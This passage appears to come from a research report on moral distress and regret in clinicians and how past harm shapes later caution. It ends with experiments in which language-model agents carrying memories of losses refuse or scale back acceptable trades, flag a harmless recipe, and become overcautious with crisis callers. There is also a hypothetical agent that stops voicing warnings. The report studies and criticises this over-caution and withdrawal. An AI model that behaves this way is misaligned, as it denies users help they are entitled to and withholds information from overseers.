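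In Lee, Ji and colleagues' *Moral Distress, Burnout, Turnover Intention, and Coping Strategies among Korean Nurses* (2024), burnout appears to explain most of the link between distress and wanting to leave. They surveyed 307 nurses who had cared for COVID-19 patients. More than half reported burnout, and 41% said they would or might leave within a year. Each extra point of distress on a 0-to-9 scale multiplied the odds of wanting to leave by 1.47 through burnout and by about 1.16 directly. In Toronto, by contrast, distress predicted thoughts of leaving even after the researchers accounted for burnout, and burnout added nothing to the prediction. The Korean nurses answered all the questions at once, so their survey can't show that distress led to burnout and burnout to thoughts of leaving. The Toronto study gives better evidence of what came first, but it included only 127 people.

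Studies consistently link moral distress to exhaustion. Orgambídez, Borrego and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals*, combined 14 studies with more than 2,200 participants and found a correlation of 0.33. Differences in moral distress therefore account for about 11% of the differences in exhaustion. They call the correlation strong in one place and moderate in another, and expect a new study to find one between 0.13 and 0.50. Only one of the 14 studies, the Toronto one, followed people over time.

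More recent surveys fall within this range. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.32 between moral distress and burnout. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral distress on emergency nurses' burnout*, found a weaker correlation of 0.20 among 333 nurses in seven Chinese hospitals. Burnout correlated more strongly, and negatively, with moral courage (−0.41). The study excluded nurses who were in the process of resigning, who are among the people most relevant to the crescendo model.

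Moral distress also correlates with wanting to leave the job. In *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia*, a 2026 survey of 160 nurses, the correlation was 0.33. Distress, experience, department and three other characteristics together explained 15% of the differences in how much the nurses wanted to leave. *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams* found a correlation of 0.52 in Serbia and describes the results as consistent with the crescendo effect. They are, but a survey taken at one time can't show that distress has built up, because the teams might have been just as distressed in their first month.

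In *Registered Nurses' and nursing students' perspectives on moral distress and its effects*, Watts, Sydor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 articles from 2010 to 2021. All 42 of the purely quantitative studies were cross-sectional, surveying each person only once. Such studies can show that distressed nurses are often exhausted, but they can't test the crescendo effect, which is a claim about what happens to the same nurse over several years.

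### Withdrawal at the bedside

Lee and colleagues also invited the Korean nurses to describe, in their own words, how they dealt with moral distress, and 246 did. Some had given up trying to change anything. One nurse began doing only assigned tasks, another spoke only when absolutely necessary, and a third often overlooked patients' minor requests. A fourth used to look for outside resources to help patients recover, but got no support or encouragement and some criticism, and eventually stopped making the extra effort.

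Other nurses became more active. One had watched a terminally ill cancer patient, who had refused life-sustaining treatment, go through numerous tests without adequate pain relief. The nurse called it the most harrowing experience and now raises concerns directly with senior doctors. This is one of the clearest cases in these studies of a painful memory that seems to have improved later conduct. But the improvement may have come from the lesson rather than the pain, since a nurse could follow a rule like "speak to the senior doctor early" without remaining distressed about the patient.

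Jansen, Hem and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 nurses at two Norwegian hospitals for *Coping with moral distress on acute psychiatric wards*. The nurses' work sometimes included giving medication by force, so they were troubled partly by things they had done themselves. Some coped by seeing themselves as part of a system in which doctors make decisions and nurses carry them out. One pointed out that if she refused to give a drug, a colleague would have to do it. An experienced nurse could switch off quickly after work but worried about having become "cold and blasé". Another tended to shut off her feelings when she was tired, and patients sometimes remarked that she seemed absent. Some took a day off or went on sick leave when problems piled up.

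Even after becoming numb, these nurses were sometimes still troubled by their memories. Several said they never took work home, then described lying awake over an episode or being too drained to see friends. Others blamed themselves when a patient became violent, even when the ward was short-staffed. One felt she should have prepared herself better. Her self-blame resembles the guilt of McConnell's driver, which doesn't depend on being at fault, and it gave her nothing definite to do differently.

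On one ward, the nurses discussed ethical problems almost every day, and the head nurse listened to criticism. Nurses there said that talking helped them stay in the job. One explained that even if they could have handled something differently, that didn't mean they had handled it wrongly. This is close to the consolation Williams thought people should offer the lorry driver. The discussions also gave the nurses a chance to work out what to change. But the heads of the units chose whom to invite, so these interviews may not represent the nurses who were coping worst or complaining most.

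Withdrawal can sustain itself, much like the hot stove effect. A nurse who stops raising concerns because a manager ignored them won't find out whether the next manager would listen. Her silence also deprives the hospital of information. An AI agent that withdrew like this would still delete every table it was told to, but it would no longer mention that the inventory looked out of date. It would never refuse a request, so the company might not notice the problem until another customer lost an archive.

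The surveys measured distress, burnout and plans to leave, and the interviews describe withdrawal, but none of these studies measured over-caution. A withdrawn nurse does less than her patient needs because she has stopped trying, while an over-cautious nurse may be trying very hard when she keeps a steady patient in bed for fear of a fall, even though walking would do him more good. To detect over-caution, researchers would have to compare what nurses did with what would have been best for the patient, which a questionnaire about feelings can't do.

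Researchers may even have praised some over-caution. Lee and colleagues list strict infection control, including a ban on contact between patients, as a positive way of coping. That may well have been right during a pandemic, but isolation also harms patients, and nobody compared the infections prevented with the loneliness caused. Watts and colleagues' large review set out to examine how moral distress affects nurses' health, well-being and careers, but not the quality of their decisions. Hamric had listed effects on patients among the subjects for future research in 2012.

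These studies therefore give little support to the idea that carrying traces of past harm makes people refuse acceptable risks. They do document that people who feel powerless may stop noticing problems, stop speaking up or leave. Records of what clinicians did after their own errors come closer to testing whether past harm makes people too cautious.

### Attempts to reduce moral distress

If residue makes nurses withdraw, relieving it might keep them engaged. In 2012 Hamric found only three studies of interventions, all educational, one of which showed no change in moral distress. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 map of the evidence, includes 21 studies that measured moral distress directly and allowed some conclusion about whether it had changed. Eight found a statistically significant reduction, four had mixed results, eight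 found no significant change and one found an increase.

All eight reductions came from education, ethics consultation or, in one case, a package of mindfulness exercises. None came from debriefing, so the main support for debriefing is accounts like those of the Norwegian nurses. Two of the four randomised trials found a reduction, as did one of the five non-randomised studies with a comparison group and five of the twelve studies with no comparison group. Studies with no comparison group are the easiest to misread, because if a hospital starts a course when its nurses are unusually distressed, their scores will probably fall afterwards whether or not the course helps.

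The map records the direction of each result but not its size, because this type of review doesn't assess effectiveness. A statistically significant reduction could be too small to matter. *Reducing moral distress through interdisciplinary collaboration* reports that a one-point difference on the 0-to-10 moral distress thermometer has separated nurses who had considered leaving from nurses who had actually left. An intervention that lowered scores by a tenth of a point would be unlikely to keep many people in their jobs.

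A finding of no significant change is also hard to interpret when a study is small. *An educational program of reducing moral distress (PRMD) in nurses* describes a three-month programme for 40 nurses, whose distress scores before the programme differed significantly from their scores in the two months after it. A trial that split 40 nurses evenly between such a programme and a waiting list would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop in distress of half a standard deviation, which is about 37 points on the MMD-HP for nurses. Some of the eight studies that found no change may therefore have missed a useful effect.

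Evidence for resilience training is more indirect. Moral resilience is the ability to keep or recover one's integrity under moral strain. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, it statistically accounted for about a quarter of the link between distress and burnout. Resilience might protect nurses, but burnout could just as well make them feel less resilient. Some settings have hardly any evidence. Lamoureux, Mitchell and Forster (2024), in *Moral distress among acute mental health nurses*, searched for studies up to October 2022 and found no tested intervention for these nurses, whose job can include restraining patients.

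Even a large drop in distress would not show that nurses were making better decisions, because a nurse who no longer cared what happened to her patients would also report less distress. Ethics consultation has the advantage that it can change the treatment itself, for instance by helping the nurses get Mr. Jones's wife and doctors to agree on a safe dose of the sedative. A course in breathing exercises does not itself make him less violent, but it might help a nurse think clearly enough to argue for the sedative. To test that, a trial would have to record what she did next as well as how she felt.

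### Understaffing and other causes that nurses did not choose

Many of the situations that distress nurses most are also exhausting. In Toronto, the items with the highest scores included poor communication within the team, having too many patients to look after safely, and poor care due to a lack of staff, equipment or beds. The Korean nurses gave their highest distress scores to being assigned an unsafe number of patients. A nurse with twice the safe number will be tired whether or not she thinks anyone has done wrong, and she will also get a high score for moral distress because the questionnaire asks about the number of patients.

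Some of the correlation between moral distress and burnout must come from workload, and these surveys can't show how much. Maunder and colleagues adjusted for age and type of job, and Lee and colleagues for age, gender, education, income and years at the hospital, but neither adjusted for the number of patients per nurse. The nurses also reported both their distress and their burnout, and someone who fills in a questionnaire after a terrible week may give worse answers to everything. Staffing records and actual resignations would help, since they don't depend on the nurse's mood when answering a survey.

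Surveys of current staff also miss nurses who have already left. If those with the heaviest residue resign, the average among the rest could stay level for years while nurses keep reaching their limit and leaving. Nikolic notes that research on moral residue has no account of how it affects a workforce, as opposed to a person, as it accumulates, including which kinds of people stay.

Understaffing also makes these nurses different from people who caused harm through their own choices. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel can change how they operate, but a nurse who has learned that twelve patients are too many will get twelve again the next night unless someone else hires more staff. Her moral residue may persist because the understaffing does, rather than because she dwells on the past. Epstein and Hamric made a similar point when they objected to repeatedly exposing skilled people to such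 situations while giving them little power to change the system.

In a survey that Orgambídez and colleagues cite, 82% of health workers thought that more staff would relieve their moral distress, while 40% thought that more training would. But researchers have mostly evaluated education, discussion and consultation.

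## How clinicians practise after harming a patient

Unlike many nurses with moral residue, a clinician who misreads a syringe or misses a diagnosis has caused the harm themselves, as the database agent did, and can change how they work afterwards. Researchers have asked such clinicians what they did next and have also examined treatment records. The findings from the records are much less encouraging than the clinicians' own accounts.

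### What doctors and nurses say they changed

Surveys usually sort the changes clinicians make after an error into constructive ones, such as checking test results in person, and defensive ones, such as hiding mistakes or avoiding similar patients.

For the best-known survey, *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?* (1991), Wu, Folkman and colleagues wrote to 254 house officers (doctors in training) at three American teaching hospitals. Of these, 114 (45%) described their most significant mistake of the past year. One had given fifty times the correct dose of a thyroid hormone, apparently without ill effect. Another had approved a junior colleague's order for 180 mg of a heart drug instead of 80 mg, and the patient died two hours after the first dose. The patient died in 31% of the cases, though many patients were already very ill and the mistake may not have been the cause.

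Almost all of these doctors (98%) reported at least one constructive change, and 18% reported a defensive one. Most said they now paid more attention to detail (82%), confirmed clinical data themselves (72%) and sought more advice (62%). Some said they kept mistakes to themselves (13%) or avoided similar patients (6%, seven doctors).

The categories behind these seemingly reassuring figures could easily hide over-caution. Nearly half the doctors said they trusted other people's judgement less, which Wu and colleagues counted as constructive. Another 26% ordered more tests, which Wu and colleagues did not class as defensive because they thought more tests might have prevented most of the mistakes. That reasoning applies to the patients who were harmed, but the doctors were now testing other patients, some of whom presumably didn't need it. One doctor wrote of worrying that any patient with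 a fever might be on the verge of sepsis. That worry might lead a doctor to catch a case others would miss, or to give antibiotics to dozens of people with colds.

Doctors who accepted responsibility for the mistake, and those who discussed it with more people, reported more constructive changes, while those who blamed an excessive workload reported fewer. Doctors who felt the hospital had been judgemental reported more defensive changes. On scales from 0 to 100, a doctor who rated the hospital 50 points more judgemental would score about 18 points higher on defensive change (coefficient 0.37).

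The link with accepting responsibility is partly built into the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues measured acceptance with three items, one of which was promising to do things differently next time. Someone who reports making that promise will probably also report having done things differently. The other two items were apologising or making amends, and criticising or lecturing oneself. The self-criticism item is closer to carried regret, but the scale adds all three together, so it can't show whether self-criticism contributed to the link.

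Doctors who accepted more responsibility were also more distressed (a correlation of 0.58), and 81% of all the doctors felt remorse. *How house officers cope with their mistakes* (Wu, Folkman and McPhee, 1993) also found constructive change together with distress, and found that doctors who coped by escape and avoidance made defensive changes. The distress may have helped these doctors improve, or it may only have accompanied admitting fault. Bittner, who thinks people can see that they did wrong and act differently without feeling miserable, would expect the second.

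*Learning from errors in nursing practice* (Meurier, Vincent and Parmar, 1997) surveyed 129 nurses and found a similar pattern. Nurses who accepted responsibility or made a plan to solve the problem tended to make positive changes. Those who distanced themselves from the error or kept their feelings under control tended to make defensive changes, particularly not telling anyone.

*Changes in nursing practice* (Karga, Kiekkas and colleagues, 2011) studied 536 nurses, a much larger sample. Constructive changes were more likely if nurses accepted responsibility, looked for social support, or felt that senior staff had responded well. A negative response from senior staff predicted defensive changes, as did escape and avoidance. These links are probably weak, though. Their p-values lie between 0.019 and 0.041, and in a sample of 536, a simple correlation with a p-value of 0.03 would be only about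 0.09. A good response from senior staff may well help nurses to learn, but most of the variation in how nurses changed their practice must come from other factors.

Hiding errors may be much more common than the 13% found among Wu's doctors. Proto Thema's *Six in ten nurses have administered wrong medicine* (2025) describes a survey of 514 nurses at four Greek public hospitals. In it, 64% said they had made a medication error in the past year. Among those who had, 62% never reported it, and nearly half admitted hiding an error out of fear or guilt. The two surveys asked different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the Greek answers are evidence against the idea that guilt reliably leads people to repair what they did. When a nurse conceals a wrong dose, the patient goes without treatment for it and the hospital has no record for other nurses to learn from.

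In all these surveys, clinicians judged their own improvement. Wu and colleagues had no outside check on what the doctors told them, and they suspected that the doctors who didn't reply felt more defensive than those who did. A doctor who has just described a fatal mistake also has a reason to say that some good came of it.

### Second victims and peer support

In 2009, Susan Scott and colleagues at the University of Missouri published a study of the longer-term effects, based on interviews with 31 second victims, including 11 nurses and 10 doctors. They described six stages of recovery. The first is chaos, as the clinician tries to understand what went wrong, often while still caring for the patient. Intrusive reflections follow, and the clinician keeps replaying the event and doubts their own competence. They then try to restore their standing among colleagues, go through the hospital's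 investigation (a stage Scott's group called "enduring the inquisition") and look for emotional support.

The sixth stage, moving on, can end in three ways. Some people drop out by changing their role or leaving the profession. Others survive, doing their job adequately but remaining troubled by what happened. The rest thrive by making something good of the experience, for example by improving how their unit works.

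Survivors come closest to what this report calls carried regret. Scott's scheme describes them as performing "adequately", which could apply both to a doctor who has become usefully careful and to one who orders a scan for every headache, so it does not show whether the regret makes them better or worse at their work. Interviews at a hospital are also likely to miss people who dropped out altogether.

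Lasting distress after an error is common. In 2020 Isolde Busch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of 11,649 health workers who had been involved in adverse events. About 81% had troubling memories, 72% felt regret or remorse, and 56% feared making another error. Such studies mostly reach people who choose to answer, and many cover events from any point in a career, so the figures don't mean four in five clinicians are troubled at any given time.

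Many hospitals now offer peer support, in which trained colleagues talk to a clinician soon after an event. Johns Hopkins Hospital runs a team called RISE that staff can call at any hour. Evaluations of such programmes have mostly looked at whether staff use them, value them and stay in their jobs. Those are good reasons to offer support, but they are little help in judging whether clinicians practise more safely after receiving it.

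The surveys of errors provide some indirect evidence that talking about a mistake may help. Karga's nurses reported more constructive changes if they had more social support, as did Wu's doctors if they discussed the mistake more widely. Talking might help because it relieves distress, or because a colleague can point out what to do differently. One of Wu's doctors found it hard to present a mistake to peers, but felt more respected afterwards than for presenting a brilliant diagnosis. However, about half of the mistakes that came up at a hospital conference were discussed without anyone addressing what the doctors considered the tough issues. Wu and colleagues also warned that people who talk openly may be the kind of people who would have improved anyway.

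### Warfarin after a bleed

Treatment records avoid the problem of self-report because they show what clinicians did. The main studies that use these records concern doctors, who choose the drug or operation, so researchers can compare their decisions.

The clearest example involves atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots and strokes. Warfarin makes clots less likely but can cause severe bleeding, so a doctor may see a patient bleed because of the drug or have a stroke that it would have prevented.

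Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used health records from Ontario to study both cases. They studied 530 doctors who had a patient admitted with a serious bleed while taking warfarin. For each doctor, they compared the last other patient with atrial fibrillation treated in the 90 days before the bleed with the first treated in the 90 days after it. They did the same for 704 doctors whose patients had strokes while not taking warfarin. Comparing each doctor with himself or herself removes the effect of lasting differences between cautious and bold doctors. They also made comparisons covering the rest of the year.

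The table gives the odds that a later patient received warfarin, relative to the odds before the event. A value of 1 means no change, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
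| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

Before a bleed, these doctors prescribed warfarin to about 48 in 100 patients. An odds ratio of 0.60 brings that down to about 36. The effect was larger after three months than at first, perhaps because some doctors didn't hear of the bleed straight away. It was still present at the end of the year. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, a group of heart and blood-pressure drugs, hardly changed, so the doctors had not become wary of prescribing in general.

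Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in prescribing after a patient who had not been given the drug had a stroke. But the best estimate for the second half of the year is that the odds of prescribing rose by more than a fifth, and the study had a good chance of detecting a rise only if it was 30% or more. So the study doesn't quite prove that doctors ignore the harm they do by withholding a drug, as people often say it does. Doctors clearly reacted more to bleeds than to strokes, but they may have reacted somewhat to strokes too.

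Changes in a doctor's enthusiasm for warfarin over the years might also explain part of the pattern. When a doctor is more enthusiastic, more of their patients take the drug, so one of them is more likely to bleed. Prescribing would then fall as the enthusiasm faded, even if the doctor never thought about the bleed again. The same process would make prescribing rise after strokes in untreated patients, and the later estimates do point that way. It seems unlikely to account for a drop from 48 to 36 patients in 100, though the records can't rule it out.

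Choudhry and colleagues suggest two psychological causes. One is that a dramatic bleed is easy to recall, which makes bleeding seem more likely than it is. The other is what the physician Alvan Feinstein called the chagrin factor, meaning that doctors avoid the choices they would most regret, and they regret harm from a treatment they gave more than harm from one they withheld. A stroke is dramatic too, so ease of recall alone doesn't easily explain why doctors reacted less to it, though they might also fail to connect a stroke with the lack of a prescription. In a note to a Japanese government committee considering compensation for the side effects of cancer drugs, the physician Yusuke Nakamura explained the result by saying that doctors attribute the stroke to the disease and the bleed to themselves.

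We can't tell from the records which cause matters more, partly because they don't show who felt responsible. Choudhry and colleagues assigned each patient to the doctor who billed for most of the patient's heart care in the six months after the event. Some of those doctors may have inherited the prescription from a colleague. They would have had a vivid example of a bleed but less reason for regret, because they hadn't caused it.

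Choudhry and colleagues did not measure whether later patients had more strokes, but about 92% of these patients were at high risk of one under the guidelines of the time. Warfarin was also already underused, with only 30 to 60% of suitable patients getting it. If the drug prevents three strokes and causes one serious bleed a year for every 100 such patients, a fall in prescribing of 12 percentage points would leave 120 more patients in every 1,000 untreated, leading to 3.6 extra strokes and 1.2 fewer bleeds each year. On those figures, the fall in prescribing is over-caution, and it is the most direct evidence of over-caution in the clinical research.

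### Why one bleed should change so little

Suppose a doctor has read trials of warfarin in which 1,000 people were treated for a year and 10 had a serious bleed, a rate of 1%. If the doctor's next patient bleeds, the count becomes 11 in 1,001, or 1.1%. If a bleed is about as bad as a stroke, warfarin remains worthwhile until the bleeding rate reaches 3%, the share of patients the drug saves from a stroke. The doctor would have to see 21 bleeds in a row before the estimate passed 3%.

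Suppose a doctor relies only on personal experience. The first 25 patients on warfarin do not bleed, but the 26th does, so the bleeding rate the doctor has observed rises from zero to 3.8%. The doctor stops prescribing warfarin and, because of the hot stove effect, may never learn that the patient was unlucky.

Uneventful cases count as evidence too. Each patient who takes warfarin for a year without bleeding should lower the first doctor's estimate very slightly. After 99 such patients, the estimate should be back at exactly 1%, with no remaining influence from the bleed. But those 99 patients gave the doctor nothing to remember, so a doctor who relies on memory will raise the estimate after a bleed and never lower it again.

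One event should change a doctor's practice a lot when it exposes a fault the earlier evidence did not cover. If the bleed happened because the clinic had been misreading blood tests, the warfarin trials did not cover that error, and every patient at the clinic is at risk until somebody fixes it. The doctor should then correct the testing and go on prescribing. The loss of archive_07 was partly an event of this kind, since it showed that the inventory could label live data as a test. It showed much less about the overall danger of deleting tables.

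### Switching methods in the delivery room

Doctors who deliver babies see complications far more often than most doctors see a severe bleed on warfarin, and they react less to each one. In *Heuristics in the delivery room* (Science, 2021), the health economist Manasvini Singh analysed 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors over 21 years at two academic hospitals. Singh examined whether a complication in one delivery, such as heavy bleeding or fetal distress, affected how the same doctor delivered the next patient's baby.

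Doctors were more likely to switch delivery methods after a complication with either one. According to UMass Amherst, where Singh worked, a complicated caesarean raised the chance that the doctor would deliver the next baby vaginally by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. A complicated vaginal delivery raised the chance of a caesarean next by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The ranges reflect different statistical models. Even the highest estimate amounts to only 24 additional switches per 1,000 deliveries that follow a complicated caesarean.

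The two patients were connected only by seeing the same doctor one after the other. A hectic night on the ward would hardly explain why doctors did fewer caesareans after one had gone badly, though it might cause both a complication and a hasty caesarean an hour later. Because doctors switched in both directions, they were avoiding whichever method had just gone wrong, not simply becoming more cautious.

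Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, calls the habit "win-stay/lose-shift", a rule of keeping a strategy after a good result and changing it after a bad one. This gives the last patient far too much weight and earlier patients almost none. The habit is very different from regret that never fades, but both can lead a doctor to choose a treatment for reasons unrelated to the current patient, so a short-lived trace can still be harmful. The warning signal in the gambling studies was just as brief, but it concerned the deck the player was about to draw from, whereas the doctor's last complication happened to a different patient.

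Singh's evidence that patients fared worse is partly indirect. She describes the effects on their health as sub-optimal and argues that an unsuitable delivery method can do long-term harm to mother and baby. She adds that nobody has shown that switching after a complication prevents another one. In *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, an article about the research for general readers in The Conversation, she suggests that doctors overcorrect. That seems right, but the effects are one or two percentage points, so most patients would have had the same kind of delivery whatever happened to the doctor's previous patient.

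### Heart surgeons and their colleagues

Neither the warfarin study nor the delivery study directly measured skill. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) came closer by testing whether surgeons' patients were more likely to survive after an earlier patient had died.

The study covered 6,516 bypass operations performed on a beating heart by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The technique was new in the late 1990s and hard to master, since surgeons normally stopped the heart first. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital. They estimated how a surgeon's past successes and failures affected the next patient's risk, adjusting for each patient's age and illnesses, the hospital, the date and lasting differences between surgeons.

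Surgeons did worse after their own failures. Each earlier death raised a later patient's odds of dying by about 19%, while each success lowered them by about 0.7%. The death of another surgeon's patient at the same hospital lowered the odds by about 3.5%, although the evidence for this effect is weaker (p < 0.10). Colleagues' successes and outcomes at other hospitals made no detectable difference.

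The colleagues resemble the lucky driver in Wolf's story, who reads about another man's accident and immediately books a brake check. They learned from a death they had not caused, which suggests that people can learn from a harm without the regret of having caused it. For the hospital as a whole, though, the gain may be small. If six such surgeons did equal numbers of operations there, the death of one surgeon's patient would raise the odds by 19% for that surgeon's patients and lower them by 3.5% for the other five surgeons' patients, so the two effects would almost cancel out.

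KC and colleagues explain the result by how people assign blame. Surgeons may blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, and so see nothing to change, but blame a colleague's failures on the colleague's choices and resolve not to repeat them. This would fit the surveys, in which doctors and nurses who accepted responsibility reported more improvement. It would also mean that surgeons did badly because they learned too little from the death.

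Lingering regret could also explain these numbers. A surgeon still shaken by a death might hesitate at the wrong moment or lose confidence in a technique that requires a steady hand. KC and colleagues say their design can't identify the mechanism. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to ask surgeons what they thought caused each death and how they felt about it, then follow their next operations.

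The surgeons may also not have reacted to the deaths. If a surgeon's eyesight began to fail in 2005, more patients would die that year and even more the year after, and the data would make it look as though the earlier deaths had caused the later ones. Harder cases could have the same effect. KC and colleagues found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of later patients, which makes harder cases a less likely explanation. They had no similar check for a gradual loss of skill.

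Nearly all of Wu's doctors said they had improved after a mistake, while these surgeons' results got worse after a death. Besides being studied differently, the two groups had experienced different kinds of events. Wu asked trainees about their own mistakes, most of which had a fairly clear lesson, such as reading the label on the syringe. A patient can die after heart surgery even when the surgeon did everything well. That surgeon, like Williams's lorry driver, has to live with the death but has nothing to learn from it.

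In KC and colleagues' data, a failure seemed less damaging, or more useful, to surgeons who had more past successes and to surgeons whose colleagues had also lost patients. Past successes may help because a surgeon with many good results can admit a mistake without concluding that they are incompetent. Another possible reason is that a surgeon who has done 200 operations has more cases to compare a death with than one who has done ten.

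A later study qualifies the finding that surgeons don't learn from their own failures. Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park used data on more than 300 heart surgeons who did bypass operations at 133 Californian hospitals between 2003 and 2018. As Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, the surgeons' performance at first improved as patient deaths accumulated, then declined. The decline began later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise or a specialisation in patient care.

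Lee and Park think that each death gives a surgeon more to learn from but also reduces the motivation to learn, and that the second effect eventually outweighs the first. This resembles the crescendo effect, and the evidence is better than the nurses' questionnaires because it comes from patient outcomes. However, the researchers inferred motivation from the surgeons' results rather than measuring it. Surgeons who have had many patients die may be discouraged, or they may be surgeons who would have had many deaths anyway.

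Both studies found that a surgeon can go on operating for years while getting worse after repeated failures, but they differ on the first few deaths. KC and colleagues found that these made surgeons' later results worse on average, while Lee and Park found that surgeons learned from them. The Massachusetts surgeons in the KC study were learning a new technique, so an early death might have shaken them more. Lee and Park's study is probably the better guide to bypass surgery in general, because it had over four times as many surgeons as KC's 71 and allowed the effect to change direction as deaths accumulated.

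## Experiments with language-model agents that remember harm or failure

Researchers can easily start several copies of an AI agent from the same state, give each a different trace of the same harm, and offer them all the same choice. They can't run this kind of experiment on a surgeon whose patient has died. Most of the experiments so far are small, though, and they tend to leave out the most useful comparison, between carrying regret and carrying a well-written lesson.

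### An agent designed not to draw lessons

The life story that Mopgar gave to a trading agent comes from a four-part design. Each part prompts the same language model without changing its weights.

When something irreversible happens, the Consequence Processor has the model state the facts, interpret the loss in light of the story so far, and write a first-person, present-tense passage about it. The Character State is that story, which incorporates each new passage and is included in every later prompt. Before each reply, the Anticipatory Scan has the model write down what it carries into the moment, name the worst outcome it imagines, and rate its dread as low, medium, high or extreme. After each exchange, the Story Update selects the one detail that "stays" and works it into the story.

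Mopgar, who cites Damasio's patients as a reason for this work, set an unusual standard for the agents that talked to people in crisis. What they write must stay in the present tense, keep to specific details and draw no lesson. An agent that writes "I have learned" or "I will be more careful" fails because it has turned an experience into a policy. By this standard, the database agent would fail if it wrote down that it should restore a backup before deleting a table.

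The trading agent seems to have relied on lessons anyway. In one run it accepted a moderate trade because the offer involved no insider selling, wasn't in biotechnology and didn't depend on a single announcement. An agent could store that checklist of danger signs without any story.

### Trading and content moderation

In Mopgar's trading test, an agent could enter a trade, take a reduced position or refuse. Three agents remembered the same two losses in different formats, and a fourth had never lost anything. The table shows what they did in ten runs.

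| What the agent remembered | High-risk trade | Moderate trade |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | Reduced 9, refused 1 | Reduced 9, entered 1 |
| Amounts and penalty scores | Refused 10 | Refused 9, reduced 1 |
| Plain account of the losses | Refused 10 | Reduced 10 |
| Life story | Refused 10 | Reduced 9, refused 1 |

Mopgar stresses the difference between the results for the penalty scores and the life story on the moderate trade, which is too large to be chance. But the plain account did as well as the life story on both trades, and neither made the agent much warier of the moderate trade than an agent with no losses. On this evidence, the plain account was enough and the regret added nothing.

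The agent with penalty scores also had less information. It had a record of losing $8,000 on its first trade, for a penalty of −0.08, but not of having bought a technology stock whose rise then reversed. It also had no record that the second loss followed a failed drug trial. An agent without information about what went wrong has some reason to distrust every offer. The result is also poor evidence about a fixed penalty like the $50 in the database example, because the model received the scores only as text and no software subtracted them from anything.

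In an earlier single run, the agent with the life story entered the moderate trade outright, while the agent with the plain account took only a reduced position. Mopgar interpreted this as a sign that the agent with the story had finer judgement, but that agent never entered outright in the ten later runs.

The content moderation test had similar results. The agents remembered removing a journalist's accurate article and leaving up a post that led a reader to stop taking essential medication. They then judged a harmless chicken soup recipe with a joke that the soup was better than anything from the pharmacy. The agent with penalty scores flagged it in three of five runs, while the agents with the plain account and the life story allowed it every time. The agent with the plain account passed a doubtful article about statins to a human in all five runs. The agent with the life story did so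 in three runs, gave an unclear answer in one, and removed the article in one, which was the same kind of act that had harmed the journalist.

Mopgar nevertheless concludes that something that works like suffering "appears necessary" for this kind of judgement, because rules and numbers lack its sensitivity to context. But none of the agents received a rule drawn from its losses. A rule such as "avoid trades that depend on a single announcement" might have worked at least as well as the story.

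### Callers in crisis

Mopgar also had agents act as crisis counsellors for simulated callers. The first caller, Elena, worked in palliative care and had thoughts of suicide. She left after eight exchanges, unsure whether talking had helped. One of the agent's replies to her had broken off mid-word, and the agent's story kept returning to the fragment. The next morning, the agent read a news report of a palliative care worker's suicide and concluded, without being told, that the worker was Elena. Her death stayed in its story from then on, but the agent never drew the practical lesson that it should make sure its replies are sent in full.

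The agent was then too careful with the next caller, Mark. It connected his silences with Elena and said so little that he asked whether it was listening. The agent told him it was scared of losing him. He stayed for a while but left saying that the conversation wasn't helping. Mopgar accepts that the caution was sometimes excessive and compares it to the way people misjudge situations after a loss. A caller in Mark's position shouldn't have to deal with his counsellor's fears as well.

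A longer run tracked the agent's dread through four losses. Between losses, the agent received the same four messages from Priya, a teacher who has had a hard year but has a supportive partner and is not in crisis. With low dread scored as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, the agent's dread with Priya averaged 0.25 before any loss and 0.75 after a caller vanished mid-conversation. It was still 0.75 after a second caller had given up on the agent, a third had hurt herself and a fourth had died.

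Three people then told the agent that it had helped them or left them steadier, and its average with Priya fell to 0.50. A copy that had three neutral conversations instead stayed at 0.75.

Mopgar interprets these results as wisdom. The dread rose once and then levelled off, so there was no sign of a crescendo effect. The agent could still tell an ordinary caller from one in danger. With Jamie, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, its average was 1.40 after the four losses.

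But the rise also looks like over-caution. Priya sent the same messages every time, so she was in no more danger after the losses than before. If the dread had been an estimate of how often callers come to harm, the later losses should have raised it further, especially the death. Instead, one bad experience raised it, and even good news didn't return it to its original level.

The ratings don't fit Mopgar's explanation that the agent had learned to doubt whether a supportive partner is enough. The agent's dread when Priya mentioned her partner was medium before any loss and medium after every loss. Its dread at her first two messages did rise after the losses, which suggests a more general wariness of callers. After the good news, the rating for the partner fell to low, while the agent remained warier of her first two messages than it had been at the start.

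The test also had no result that would clearly have counted as over-caution. Mopgar treats a return to 0.25 as forgetting, so dread that never fully subsides counts in the design's favour. The numbers are also fragile because each comes from a single run. Changing the rating of one of Priya's four messages by one step shifts the average by 0.25, so the whole effect of the good news is a single changed rating.

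The agent also rated its own dread just after reading its story and being asked what it carried, but that rating doesn't show how it treated Priya. It might have wisely asked her one more careful question, or been over-cautious and sent her to an emergency service she didn't need. To tell wisdom from over-caution, someone would have to score the replies without knowing which losses came before them.

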